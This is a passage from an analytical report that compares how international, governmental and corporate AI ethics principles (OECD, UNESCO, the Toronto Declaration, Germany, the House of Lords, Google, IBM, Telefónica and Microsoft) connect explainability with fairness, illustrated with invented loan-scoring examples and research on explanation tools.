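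By about 2020, 13 of the 19 countries in the G20 had signed up to the OECD text. The governments of the other six (China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa) supported the same five principles through the G20. This is evidence that these six governments could accept the wording, but not that they arrived at the same ideas independently.

A Council of Europe paper written after September 2024 names the five OECD principles in a single sentence. A survey would record both fairness and explainability from that list, but the sentence omits the passage about challenging a result, which is the part of the OECD text that comes closest to linking the two. Each summary of this kind adds another document in which the two principles appear together without that passage.

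### UNESCO's ten principles

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) is much longer, with 141 numbered paragraphs. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, sets out ten principles and applies them to 11 areas of policy.

UNESCO's principle of fairness and non-discrimination is mainly about access. UNESCO wants the benefits of AI to reach every age group, language group and region, and wants technologically advanced countries to share them with the least advanced. It asks organisations to make all reasonable efforts to avoid discriminatory results, and says people should have an effective remedy against discrimination and biased decisions. None of the principle's three paragraphs is about explanation.

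Six passages elsewhere in the texts, mostly under transparency and explainability, connect information about AI systems with discrimination, inequality, a fair hearing or the chance to appeal.

| Paragraph | What UNESCO wrote | Type of link | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | A lack of transparency could stop people challenging decisions, and so infringe the right to a fair trial and effective remedy | Contest claim | Mention |
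| 38 | People should have access to the reasons for decisions that affect their rights, and to a member of staff who can correct them | Contest claim, without naming fairness | Recommendation |
| 39 | Transparency allows public scrutiny that can decrease discrimination | Detection claim | Mention |
| 51 | States should set enforceable transparency rules so that they can assess AI's effect on poverty and the gap between rich and poor | Detection claim, applied to inequality | Recommendation |
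| 66 | States should require organisations to disclose and combat stereotyping in AI results and data | Disclosure of discrimination already found | Recommendation |
| 113 | Online platforms should tell users why they removed content and let them appeal | Contest claim, without naming fairness | Recommendation |

Paragraph 37 goes further than anything in the OECD text because it mentions a fair trial, which is a recognised form of procedural fairness. An applicant refused by a bank would have a trial only if she sued, and she might then lose because she could not find out how the software had reached its result. UNESCO's fairness principle, eight paragraphs earlier, entitles people to a remedy against discrimination, and paragraph 37 warns that secrecy can deprive them of a remedy. Together the two passages link transparency to fairness, but the reader has to combine them.

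In paragraph 37, UNESCO says cautiously that a lack of transparency "could" undermine a challenge and "may" infringe the right to a fair hearing. But it also says that this lack limits the areas in which organisations can legally use these systems. None of the three texts comes closer to requiring transparency as a condition of use in order to protect that right, although UNESCO presents the limit as a consequence of existing law and not as a new rule.

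In paragraph 38, UNESCO asks for a designated staff member who can review and correct the decision if someone challenges it. It states access to reasons separately from the right to respond, so a person could ask for the reasons without intending to appeal. This is compatible with the constitutive claim that giving reasons is part of treating people fairly, but UNESCO does not make that claim.

This paragraph of the UNESCO text gives people access to reasons only for decisions that affect their "rights and freedoms". The OECD's version is broader, since anyone adversely affected by a system should be able to challenge the result. Nobody has a right to a loan, so a bank might argue that UNESCO's wording does not cover an ordinary refusal, but this would be harder to argue about the OECD's.

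UNESCO's paragraph 39 contains the clearest detection claim in the three texts. The public would do the detecting, which in practice would often mean journalists, researchers and campaign groups. They would mostly need information about the whole system, such as its test results for men and women. UNESCO adds that transparency may include insight into the factors behind a particular decision and into whether fairness measures are in place. Transparency may also require organisations to share code or datasets where there is a serious threat to human rights.

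Paragraph 51 of the UNESCO text links transparency to fairness without using the word "fairness". UNESCO wants governments to ensure that AI does not widen the gap between rich and poor, and argues that they need access to information, including information that companies hold, to do so. Transparency is therefore a means to a fairer distribution of wealth, which is a kind of outcome fairness. This use of transparency has little to do with explaining decisions to the people concerned.

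An organisation has to find stereotyping in its results before it can disclose it. Disclosure under paragraph 66 therefore serves to hold the organisation accountable for the problem, whereas disclosure is usually said to help detect it.

UNESCO's firmest demand for explanations is in paragraph 40, which says organisations should give a meaningful explanation with any decision whose effects are not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk. UNESCO does not mention fairness there, and its reason is that the result would not otherwise count as transparent. Its wording is mild in the passages that connect transparency with discrimination or a fair trial.

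The OECD and UNESCO texts each have one principle that names fairness and another that names transparency and explainability, so a survey that recorded only whether each principle was present would give them identical entries. The UNESCO text states the detection claim outright and connects the contest claim with a fair trial, while the OECD text does neither.

### What governments agreed to

The OECD principles started with 42 adherents, according to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD's overview of the principles now gives 47. The total may have since risen to 48, as Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* describes Saudi Arabia as one of ten adherents from outside the OECD, which has 38 members.

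An OECD recommendation is not legally binding. The OECD calls it a "political commitment" and expects adherents to do their best to implement it. The wording was a little firmer in an OECD copy of the text from about 2020, where the OECD expected them to "do their utmost to fully implement" a recommendation. The main check is a report on how adherents are carrying it out. The first, in 2024, found that they were implementing the principles, and the next is due within five years of the revision.

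All 193 member states of UNESCO adopted its text in November 2021. They agreed to apply it "on a voluntary basis", through laws or other measures of their choice, and to monitor their own progress. UNESCO offers methods for assessing how ready they are and what effects an AI system might have.

According to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021), 102 member states sent representatives to negotiate the draft UNESCO Recommendation at meetings in April and June 2021. The other 91 adopted the text without taking part in those meetings. The United States, which had signed the OECD principles, was not then a member of UNESCO and attended only as an observer.

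Adoption is also weak evidence of what governments do. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) points out that some of the states that adopted the text, which rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance, are known to use AI for that purpose. Such a government could just as easily adopt paragraph 39 without opening its own systems to public scrutiny.

Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3*, a comparison of AI rules across countries, finds that governments share two main concerns about transparency and explainability but choose different requirements to address them. One concern is that people may mistake an AI system for a human, and the other is that people do not know which factors lie behind its decisions. A government could address both without checking whether those decisions were fair.

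## The Toronto Declaration and the German AI strategy

UNESCO states in one sentence of a long text that public scrutiny of AI can reduce discrimination. Three years earlier, in 2018, two human rights organisations devoted the Toronto Declaration to discrimination by machine learning systems and based its demands for transparency on the right to equality. Fjeld and colleagues cited it in the Harvard survey, along with texts by the German government, the European Commission and CEPEJ. The four texts differ most in who should receive the explanation, which matters because an applicant and an auditor can use it to find different kinds of discrimination.

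### Transparency as a consequence of the right to equality

Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now led the drafting of the Toronto Declaration, whose subtitle is *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*. According to Amnesty International's *Human rights for the age of artificial intelligence* (2018), a committee of activists and academics worked on the draft, and more than 30 experts finished it at a one-day meeting on 15 May 2018. The two organisations published it the next day. Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation endorsed it, and Access Now, in *The Toronto Declaration* (2018), invited companies and governments to do the same.

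The Toronto Declaration starts from human rights law rather than ethics. It argues that this law already binds states and that companies have a responsibility to respect it, so it sets out what existing rights require of anyone who uses machine learning. It adopts the UN Human Rights Committee's definition of discrimination, which covers any distinction on grounds such as race, sex or religion that has "the purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. A bank can therefore discriminate without meaning to. The declaration also tells companies to look for indirect discrimination, where treatment seems neutral but leaves one group worse off.

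The Toronto Declaration bases the duties of states on that definition. States must not use tools that discriminate or lead to discriminatory results, so the declaration calls on them to investigate each system before and throughout its use, for instance through impact assessments, live tests and audits. They must also provide "maximum possible transparency", including explainability, so that independent bodies can scrutinise how a system affects individuals and groups and hold someone responsible.

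This is the detection claim. Fjeld and colleagues presented the passage as linking explainability to accountability, which left its connection with fairness uncertain, but the context removes most of the doubt. The Toronto Declaration lists explainability among the steps that states must take "to mitigate and reduce the harms of discrimination". Its part on remedies warns that an opaque system can leave people unaware of how it reached a decision "and whether the process was discriminatory", and that sometimes the organisation using the system cannot explain the decision either.

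The Toronto Declaration also says that states should avoid "black box systems" that nobody can hold to meaningful standards of accountability and transparency, and should not use them at all in high-risk contexts. On the scale from mention to condition, this is a condition, and a firmer one than anything in the EU expert group's, OECD or UNESCO texts. The declaration does not define "high-risk", although it names criminal justice, healthcare, welfare benefits and housing as areas where the risk may be high. It also does not specify which standards count as meaningful, so a welfare office might argue that thorough outside audits are enough for a model whose individual decisions no one can explain.

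The Toronto Declaration limits the use of black boxes only for states. Companies should disclose which risks of discrimination they have found and what they did about them, and the Declaration suggests publishing technical details and training data samples where such a risk exists. Companies should also submit systems with a significant risk of human rights abuses to independent auditors, and should not deploy a system if the risk of discrimination is too high or they cannot reduce it. A bank could use a model that nobody can explain and still follow the Declaration if it tested the results, had an outside auditor check them and published what it found.

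### What the German government wrote

The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) is mainly an economic plan. The ministries for research, economic affairs and labour wrote it after an online consultation. The government intended to spend about €3 billion by 2025 and create at least 100 professorships, and it wanted "AI made in Germany" to become a recognised mark of quality. The strategy discusses discrimination mostly under adapting the law, one of its twelve fields of action. In the consultation, some respondents feared that stricter regulation would deter investment, while others wanted rules for opaque AI decisions.

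The sentence that Fjeld and colleagues paraphrased concerns people whose data an automated system has processed. The German government wrote that these people need the chance to examine the criteria, objectives and logic behind a decision in order to challenge "undue discrimination". They should also be able to find out which of their personal data the system used. Fjeld and colleagues presented this as a claim about telling whether a decision is biased, but the government wrote about challenging the decision, so its sentence is a claim about contesting discrimination. It only implies detection, because a person has to notice discrimination, or at least suspect it, before she can challenge it.

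In the original, the German Federal Government wrote of acting against "ungerechtfertigte Benachteiligungen", literally "unjustified disadvantages". German equality law uses the same noun for discrimination, but in ordinary language it could also cover a bank marking down an applicant for a reason unrelated to sex or race.

Another change in the translation is more serious. In the heading above this passage, the government promises to assess how to make AI systems "transparent, predictable and verifiable" to prevent discrimination. "Predictable" translates *Nachvollziehbarkeit*, a term close to explainability, which means that people can follow how a result came about. A coder working from the English text could record transparency as a means of preventing discrimination and miss explainability.

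That heading and the government's plans for supervision are both closer to the detection claim than the sentence about challenges is. The government promised to review the law and, if necessary, change it so that somebody can verify whether a system discriminates. It was also considering public or private auditing bodies, to which companies might have to disclose every element of a decision-making process without giving away trade secrets. It did not explain how a company could do both. For example, the weight a lender gives to each factor is an element of the process and usually also a trade secret.

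### The Commission's communication and the courts charter

The European Commission used its sentence about understandable AI and the risk of bias twice in its April 2018 paper. The sentence appears in a footnote to "explainable AI" in a list of research topics for the EU's next budget, and in the main text, where it supports the Commission's view that people would trust the technology more if they understood how it works. To make AI non-discriminatory, the Commission instead proposed bringing more women and people from diverse backgrounds into AI development. It also promised a pilot project to gather evidence on the problems of automated decisions, including bias and discrimination.

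The Commission did not specify who should understand the system. Developers could use that understanding to correct a model before anyone relied on it, but customers could only complain afterwards.

CEPEJ's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018) groups transparency, impartiality and fairness in one principle. It defines transparency as access to the design process and impartiality as the absence of bias, but leaves fairness undefined. It asks for a balance between these values and the intellectual property of whoever makes the tools, but does not call either transparency or the absence of bias a means to the other.

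CEPEJ offers several options for striking this balance. Makers of AI tools for courts could publish their code, or explain in plain language how a system produces its results and how often it errs. Independent authorities or experts could also audit and certify the tools. In a footnote, CEPEJ quotes Villani's report to the French prime minister, which suggests that auditors could test a program's fairness by submitting invented data or creating many user profiles. Auditors would not need an explanation of the program to look for discrimination this way. CEPEJ later took up certification in a feasibility study, *Possible introduction of a mechanism for certifying artificial intelligence tools and services* (2020).

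The table has two rows each for the Toronto and German texts, because their drafters had more than one kind of recipient in mind.

| Passage | Reason for transparency | Strength | Who receives the explanation | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto Declaration, on states | Scrutiny of effects on individuals and groups | Condition in high-risk contexts | Independent bodies and the public | Independent bodies |
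| Toronto Declaration, on companies | Accountability to the people affected | Recommendation | People affected and the public | People affected, who can challenge a result |
| German strategy, on individuals | The chance to challenge discrimination | Firm recommendation | The person concerned | The person concerned |
| German strategy, on supervision | Prevention of discrimination and misuse | Proposal under review | Auditing bodies | Auditing bodies |
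| Commission's communication | Lower risk of bias or error | Recommendation | "Humans" in general | Nobody in particular |
| CEPEJ charter | No separate reason, but impartiality and fairness are in the same principle | Recommendation, subject to intellectual property | The public, authorities and experts | Authorities and experts |

### What one explanation can show

According to the German strategy, people must be able to examine the basis of a decision to challenge discrimination in it. This does not mean that examining the basis is enough, since a person may find no discrimination even where it exists. Some invented lending figures show how far each idea holds.

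Suppose a bank gives applicants points and lends to anyone with at least 60. A woman gets 35 points for her income and 25 for her repayment record, then loses five for being a woman, so the bank refuses her with a total of 55. If the bank's letter truthfully lists every factor, she can see from the letter alone that she would have qualified without the deduction. She does not need to know how the bank treated anybody else.

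Comparing approval rates could miss this. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, that the women have better repayment records on average, and that the bank approves 500 of each. Without the deduction, it would have approved 560 women. The approval rates are equal, but 60 women lost a loan because of their sex.

The German argument is strongest here, though an explanation is still not strictly necessary. An auditor could submit the woman's application twice, changing only the sex, and see the bank approve one copy and refuse the other. The applicant could hardly do this herself, because she would have to lie on a loan form.

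### What only a comparison can show

Now suppose the bank ignores sex but deducts ten points for part-time work. Another woman gets 40 points for income and 25 for her repayment record, loses ten, and also ends with 55. The bank tells her all this in its letter. The explanation is complete and true, and a man with the same income, record and hours would get the same one.

| | Applicants | Approvals | Refusals due to the deduction |
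|---|---|---|---|
| Men working full-time | 900 | 540 | 0 |
| Men working part-time | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Women working full-time | 600 | 360 | 0 |
| Women working part-time | 400 | 80 | 160 |
| All men | 1,000 | 560 | 40 |
| All women | 1,000 | 440 | 160 |

The bank approves 60 per cent of full-time workers and 20 per cent of part-time workers, whatever their sex. Without the deduction, it would approve 60 per cent of both groups, and 600 men and 600 women would get loans. The deduction lowers the women's approval rate to 79 per cent of the men's, just under the 80 per cent mark that US agencies apply to hiring. In total, 160 women and 40 men are refused loans because of the deduction, and there is no reference to sex in any of the 200 letters.

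Examining the basis of one decision is therefore not sufficient to find this kind of discrimination. It is also unnecessary, because the totals for men and women show the gap. In a note presenting its charter, CEPEJ (2018) pointed out that sorting data about people into groups can reveal discrimination that already exists. The UN definition in the Toronto Declaration covers both invented cases. An explanation works well for finding a distinction that the bank itself draws between men and women, but an unequal effect is easier to find by comparing the totals.

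The German government could reply that it asked for criteria, objectives and logic, which is more than a list of points. An applicant who learns that she was refused a loan because she works part-time may also know that most part-time workers are women, as are 400 of the 500 in the table. Together, these facts give her a reason to suspect discrimination. This reply is fair for part-time work but would fail for a factor whose connection with sex is obscure, such as the time of day when people apply.

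Individual explanations can also reveal a pattern if somebody collects them. Suppose a consumer group gathers 20 letters that give the part-time deduction as the reason, and 16 of them went to women. If men and women were equally likely to receive such a letter, 16 or more out of 20 would go to women only about six times in 1,000. The sample could be skewed because women may be more willing than men to send in their letters, and the group still would not know the approval rates. But the right to an explanation would have given the group enough evidence to ask the bank or a regulator for the totals.

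### Which disclosure would be enough

An applicant needs a full list of the factors in her case, with the points for each, to find out whether the bank counted her sex against her. Showing that women do worse overall requires the numbers of male and female applicants and approvals. The bank could publish those four numbers without explaining any decision or revealing its model. Splitting them by working hours, as in the table, would also identify the cause.

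The deduction might be justified if part-time workers repay less often, but none of these disclosures would show whether they do. Suppose that before the bank introduced the deduction, 5 per cent of both full-time and part-time workers with 60 to 65 points defaulted. The deduction would then have no basis in risk. If 12 per cent of the part-time workers had defaulted, the bank would have a defence, though a court might still ask whether a smaller deduction would be enough. The evidence is in the bank's repayment records, which a letter to an applicant would not normally include. An auditing body of the kind the German government was considering could ask for them.

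A case from the criminal courts shows how much an outsider can find without an explanation of the algorithm. A study attached to the CEPEJ charter describes COMPAS, software that some American judges use when sentencing defendants. It draws on 137 questions and rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Its developer refused to share the algorithm, but ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained data through public authorities and compared the ratings with whether defendants reoffended over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had received high-risk ratings about twice as often as white defendants.

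According to the CEPEJ experts, the company replied that black and white people were equally represented among those who did reoffend, and researchers went on to debate how to reconcile accurate prediction with avoiding discriminatory effects. Neither seeing the algorithm nor having it explained could have settled this dispute, because it was about which kind of equality matters. The experts treat the company's secrecy as a separate problem of accountability to citizens. They ask for access to an algorithm so that a defendant can dispute its scientific validity and the weight it gives to each factor.

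Comparing outcomes between groups requires knowing which group each person belongs to. The Toronto Declaration accepts that data can help to reduce discrimination, but notes that collecting it is particularly difficult for some groups and asks for additional protections. A bank that does not record ethnicity, for example, cannot publish its approvals by ethnicity. An auditor could still send it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and an applicant could still check her letter to see whether the bank had marked her down for her postcode.

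## Company principles and the House of Lords code, which list both

A month before the Toronto Declaration, a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British Parliament, proposed five principles for a national AI code. The second was: "Artificial intelligence should operate on principles of intelligibility and fairness." This wording leaves unclear whether either idea serves the other. Google, IBM, Telefónica and Microsoft mostly list the two separately, so a reader has to look for any link in the text under the headings.

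### The Lords' sentence

The code comes near the end of the House of Lords report *AI in the UK* (2018), which discusses intelligibility and prejudice in separate sections. The committee used "intelligibility" to mean either technical transparency, such as access to source code, or explainability, meaning that a system can explain the information and logic behind its decisions. It expected explanations to be more useful than source code to citizens and consumers.

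The committee considered it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It accepted that some uses might be delayed where developers could not yet provide one, as with deep neural networks. This condition is broader than the one in the Toronto Declaration, which applied only to states. But the committee justified it by saying that AI must be intelligible to become "an integral and trusted tool" in society, without mentioning discrimination or fair treatment.

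To deal with prejudice, the House of Lords committee recommended representative data, diverse teams of developers and public funding for tools to audit training datasets. These recommendations do not involve explanations, although some witnesses had connected explanations with prejudice. Konstantinos Karachalios of the IEEE's standards association said that engineers build their preferences into systems and can deal with them only once they are explicit, which is close to the detection claim. Sandra Wachter, an expert on the law of automated decisions, suggested that auditors could look for bias in opaque systems while the systems run or afterwards. The committee's auditing proposal is closer to Wachter's, since an auditor can examine a dataset without knowing how a model uses it.

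The committee also discussed a data protection bill, then before Parliament, that would let people ask an organisation to reconsider an automated decision. Wachter praised the bill for this, but the committee worried that it would cover only significant decisions made entirely by machine. The committee placed this discussion under explainability and did not describe reconsideration as a matter of fairness.

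The government welcomed the committee's report, according to Computer Weekly's *Government welcomes Lords AI report, vaunts industrial strategy* (2018). But its 2023 white paper listed explainability and fairness as separate principles, which the Lords had combined in one. SCL's *UK government publishes response to AI White Paper* (2024) lists "appropriate transparency and explainability", "fairness", and "contestability and redress" among the white paper's five principles. A regulator applying the contest claim would have to combine these three.

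### What the companies want explanations for

*AI at Google* (2018) lists seven principles, none of which has transparency in its title. Under the fourth, on accountability, Google promises "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal". The contest claim would need these elements, but Google does not say that people need explanations in order to appeal, or connect appeals to fairness.

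In its second principle, on unfair bias, Google says it will seek to avoid unjust impacts on people and that distinguishing fair from unfair bias is not always simple. It names no method for doing so and mentions testing only under safety. The Zurich researchers nevertheless cited Google among seven documents that present transparency as a means to justice and fairness. Google's original wording supports this only if appeals count as part of fairness. Otherwise, the number falls to six of 68 documents, or 9 per cent.

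In its *Principles for Trust and Transparency*, IBM says that AI must be transparent for the public to trust it, and explainable if people are to use it for important decisions. Fairness is not one of its three principles, but bias comes up under transparency, in a list of things that the company will "make clear". There IBM says that nobody can eliminate bias completely, so the company continually tests its systems and looks for new data. IBM is promising to disclose its own effort to reduce bias, and it does not say that explaining a model would help anyone find bias, though a coder might record the passage as a link between transparency and non-discrimination.

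IBM also has five "pillars", including explainability, fairness and transparency. It defines fairness as the equitable treatment of individuals or groups, and wants diverse teams that consult the communities their systems affect. Under explainability, it asks the operators of systems with significant effects on individuals to publish information such as error analysis and "levels of procedural regularity". Procedural regularity usually means that a system applies the same rules to everyone, which is part of procedural fairness. A rejected loan applicant could use this information to learn whether the bank had judged her by the same rules as other people. This is the closest IBM's pillars come to linking explainability and fairness, but IBM doesn't define the phrase or mention fairness alongside it.

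IBM's *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a guide for designers, applies similar ideas to an invented project, a virtual assistant for hotel rooms. The team builds a version of the assistant using guest data inherited from the hotel, finds that the data has made it biased, and starts again with a larger and more diverse dataset. IBM tells teams to find out where such bias came from and, in a later chapter, to keep records of a system's decision processes so that people can verify them. Those records would help trace bias, but IBM does not suggest this use in the chapter on bias. It presents explanations mainly as a feature for the hotel's guests, who should be able to ask the assistant why it is doing what it does.

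*AI Principles of Telefonica* (2018) commits the company to using technology to reduce the risk that its training data creates or reinforces discrimination. Where a decision significantly affects people's lives, Telefónica says "we will ensure we understand the logic behind the conclusions", but it does not promise to tell its customers the logic. The commitment also covers technology that Telefónica buys, and the company reserves a contractual right to check suppliers' claims about their logic and data. Telefónica's *From AI Principles to Responsible AI* adds that the level of understanding should suit the application, since advertising needs less than medical diagnosis.

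This internal understanding could help Telefónica's own analysts to find discrimination before any customer complained, although neither principle mentions that use.

### The link in Microsoft's detailed standard

Microsoft has six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The names alone do not connect any of them. The second version of the *Responsible AI Standard* (Microsoft, 2022) turns them into 17 goals for the company's product teams. Most goals have requirements that teams must meet, and many also have recommended tools and practices.

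Microsoft's first transparency goal applies to systems that inform decisions by or about people. The people who make the decisions and the people subject to them should be able to interpret the system's behaviour, and should be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Teams have to test whether each group can interpret the results "reasonably well". If a test fails, the team consults reviewers and writes a plan to close the gap, so Microsoft does not make explainability a strict condition of release.

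One of the three fairness goals covers systems that allocate resources or opportunities in areas such as finance, employment and housing. A team building loan software would have to work through these steps:

1. Identify the groups at risk of worse treatment, including combinations such as older women.
2. Check whether the data represents those groups, and collect more where it does not.
3. Set a maximum acceptable difference between the groups' approval rates.
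4. Measure the actual difference.
5. Reconsider the data, the inputs and the training method, with the aim of reducing the difference.
6. Document any "justifiable factors" behind the difference that remains, and publish both for customers.

For the fourth and sixth steps, Microsoft recommends Interpret ML, a toolkit that helps developers see how each input affects a model's results, to help teams understand what might account for differences between groups. Microsoft makes the same recommendation twice more under another fairness goal, on the quality of service that different groups receive. These four passages explicitly link explainability to fairness through a narrow version of the detection claim, in which a comparison between groups finds the gap and the explanation helps to find its cause. All four recommendations are optional and apply only if the tool is "appropriate for the system".

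The invented bank that deducts points for part-time work illustrates the recommendation. It approves 56 per cent of men and 44 per cent of women. A team that had limited the gap to five percentage points would see that it was 12, without looking inside the model. Interpret ML could then point to the part-time deduction. The team could use that explanation to remove the deduction, or to defend keeping it by recording it as a justifiable factor, even if it is unfair. Microsoft's examples of such factors, background noise in speech recognition and image resolution in facial recognition, do not show which factors would be justifiable in lending.

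The engineers receive this explanation. Microsoft recommends the same toolkit under transparency, for anyone who needs to understand a model's predictions, but does not mention fairness there. It also does not require teams to let people appeal against a decision. The public can submit feedback, but this does not give them a right to have someone reconsider a refusal.

People, as well as software, can explain a gap in performance between groups. In a blog post about the Standard, Microsoft (2022) says its fairness goals follow the method it used to improve its speech-to-text technology. One lesson was to bring in experts early, partly to understand why the system performed better for some people than for others.

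Microsoft has since connected the two principles at the top level as well. A diagram in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* presents transparency and accountability as foundations that support the other four principles, including fairness. The link is explicit but only a mention. The diagram does not show how transparency helps, and it makes the same connection with privacy and safety.

### What changed in later versions

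| Issuer | Explainability or transparency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 to 2025 | From a phrase under accountability to no mention | From a principle of its own to a clause about bias |
| IBM, since 2017 | Transparency among the first principles, explainability later a pillar | Absent from the first principles, later a pillar |
| Telefónica (2024), compared with 2018 | Same heading, weaker promise | Same heading, with inclusion added |
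| Microsoft, since 2022 | A principle, now also shown as a foundation for others | A principle throughout |

Google made the largest change. Its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) still used seven principles, but in February 2025 the company replaced them with three: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. In the new text, *AI Principles*, Google promises design, testing, monitoring and safeguards to avoid harmful outcomes and "unfair bias". This commitment is shorter than the old principle on bias but, unlike it, names methods. The new text keeps human oversight and "feedback mechanisms" but drops explanations and appeals.

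SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) focused instead on Google dropping its pledges about those two uses. Google said in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies now published common frameworks, and that countries were competing for leadership. None of these reasons shows why it dropped explanations in particular. In February, Richardson and King (2026) wrote in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* that Google was still applying its AI Principles.

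Google's 2018 principles mention both bias and explanations, but its 2025 principles mention only bias. The omission is only weak evidence that Google did not think avoiding unfair bias required explanations, because a company that shortens seven principles to three may leave out things it still believes.

The House of Lords committee recorded the three principles that IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, proposed in January 2017: helping rather than replacing workers, transparency, and training. IBM later added a fairness pillar. The earlier edition of its guide for designers, *Everyday ethics for AI*, used the heading "Fairness", which had become "Minimize bias and improve inclusivity" by 2022. *What is AI ethics?* (Clark and Kosinski, 2021), an IBM page updated in April 2026, lists fairness, explainability and transparency as separate issues.

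Telefónica now has six principles, after adding the environment and accountability. It previously promised to ensure that it understands the logic of important decisions, but now says "We try to comprehend the logic behind the results". The stated purpose is to increase users' trust. The company also wants "a fair balance between performance and explainability", where "fair" describes a trade-off rather than how people are treated.

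### Why organisations publish such lists

Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark argued in 2019 that statements of AI ethics turn social questions into technical ones. In their view, the people who write these statements discuss how to design a system well but not whether to build it. Brent Mittelstadt warned the same year that such principles may delay regulation, and that agreement on a word like "fairness" can hide disagreement about what it requires.

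The companies' tools give the first criticism some support. IBM offers developers one toolkit for explainability and another for fairness, and Microsoft recommends Interpret ML for explainability and Fairlearn for fairness. An engineer could use both kinds of toolkit without asking whether software should decide on loans at all. This fits Hagendorff's suggestion that guidelines favour principles for which engineers can develop technical fixes. However, Microsoft also advises its teams to work with members of the groups at risk, and has a list of restricted uses. Google's 2018 text also covered what the company should not build, in a section on weapons and surveillance that Google later removed.

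The evidence on delaying regulation is less direct. IBM's principles include positions on public policy, such as opposition to taxes on automation and to laws that require companies to keep data in a particular country. This shows that IBM uses the page to influence lawmakers, but neither position concerns rules on bias or explanation. Companies also had little need to persuade the House of Lords committee, which considered AI-specific regulation inappropriate at that stage.

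Witnesses before the committee disagreed about what voluntary principles can do. Mike Lynch thought they were useless because people did not agree on what was acceptable, and he wanted law instead. Eileen Burbidge, a technology investor, expected companies with ethics boards and clear principles to attract customers more easily, which would give them a commercial reason to publish their principles. When the committee asked Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia how the company ensured that staff knew and followed its principles, he struggled to answer. The committee concluded that such principles could become "a meaningless box-ticking exercise" without ways to put them into practice.

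Defenders see the lists as a first step. The committee offered its own five principles "as a starting point" and wanted an outside body to check whether organisations that signed up followed the code. In serious cases the body could withdraw its seal of approval, and the code might later form the basis of a law. The Atlantic Council (2021), an American think tank, agreed that publishing principles is easy. It thought it was harder to specify what concepts such as justice and explainability require in particular contexts, and to build organisations able to meet those requirements.

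Microsoft is the defenders' best example. Its Standard goes beyond high-level principles, as the company says. It requires a team to respond to unequal approval rates by setting a limit, measuring the gap and looking for the cause, which the team could not learn from the names of six principles. The link with explainability appears at this level of detail. But Microsoft wrote these rules for itself. Its own teams choose the limit and identify the factors that justify a remaining gap, and the company could drop the rules as easily as Google dropped its promise of explanations.

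## What research says about explanations and fairness

Microsoft advises its engineers to use an explanation toolkit to find out why a system's results differ between groups, and the German government wants rejected applicants to use explanations to challenge discrimination. Both assume that explanations can reveal unfair treatment, but research supports only a modest version of that assumption. Explanation tools sometimes expose bias that nobody has tried to hide, but an explanation that shows no bias is poor evidence that a system is fair. The claim that giving people reasons is part of treating them fairly does not depend on this research.

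### Seven claims in 175 articles

In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) reviewed researchers' claims about what explanations do for fairness. They searched an academic database and a preprint repository for articles on AI that combined "fair" or "fairness" with a word such as "explanation", "interpretable" or "transparent". By September 2022 the search had returned 1,003 records. They kept 122, followed citations to find more, and ended with 175 articles.

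Deck and colleagues then coded each statement that connects explanations with fairness, along with its context and supporting evidence, and grouped the statements into seven types. The Harvard and Zurich teams had not done this. The table lists the seven types alongside the links found in principles documents.

| What researchers claim explanations do | Nearest link in principles documents |
|---|---|
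| Help to achieve fairness in general | None in particular |
| Let people report whether a model meets a formal measure of fairness | Detection claim |
| Let people trace the source of unfairness | Detection claim, limited to finding the cause |
| Let people reduce unfairness | The repair that follows detection |
| Inform people's own judgement of fairness | Detection claim and contest claim |
| Make people feel that a system is fair | None |
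| Let people adjust a system to their own idea of fairness | Contest claim, loosely, since people change the system and not just one decision |

None of the seven types matches the constitutive claim. Deck and colleagues come closest when they discuss informational fairness, a term from organisational psychology for giving people adequate information about a decision and how it was made. Their types describe benefits of explanations, but the constitutive claim does not require explanations to have benefits.

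They also list the articles for and against each type. Those lists contain 61 articles that support the claim about reporting on formal fairness and ten that criticise it. Another 48 articles support the claim that explanations inform people's own judgement, and 39 criticise it. Some articles appear on both sides, so the totals don't show how many researchers hold each view, but researchers seem to have more doubts when people rather than formulas have to judge fairness.

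Deck and colleagues found the literature highly optimistic and saw three faults in it, including that many claims are vague. One author calls understanding a system's logic a "precondition" for fairness, and the review that found the figure of 26 out of 28 documents describes explainability as able to "guarantee fairness". The lending examples show that both statements are too strong.

The second fault is that many articles treat any use of a characteristic such as sex or race as unfair without giving a moral argument. But a university might predict success from test scores that richer applicants can improve by paying for training and retaking the test. The same score then means different things for different groups, and a model that takes group membership into account may treat poorer applicants more fairly.

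The third fault is that researchers expect explanation tools to do more than the tools can. Deck and colleagues say that "many" articles have these faults but do not count how many have each. They discarded articles whose link between explanations and fairness was too vague to yield a claim, so their sample probably understates how vague the literature is.

The evidence behind the claims is also uneven. Of the 175 articles, 76 contain conceptual work such as arguments or frameworks, 84 test a method or model on data, and only 29 study people (some do more than one). Strong claims have continued to appear since the search ended. For example, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI): from inherent explainability to large language models* (2025), a survey of techniques, lists fairness as a benefit of explanations on the grounds that uncovering bias can ensure fair decisions for everyone.

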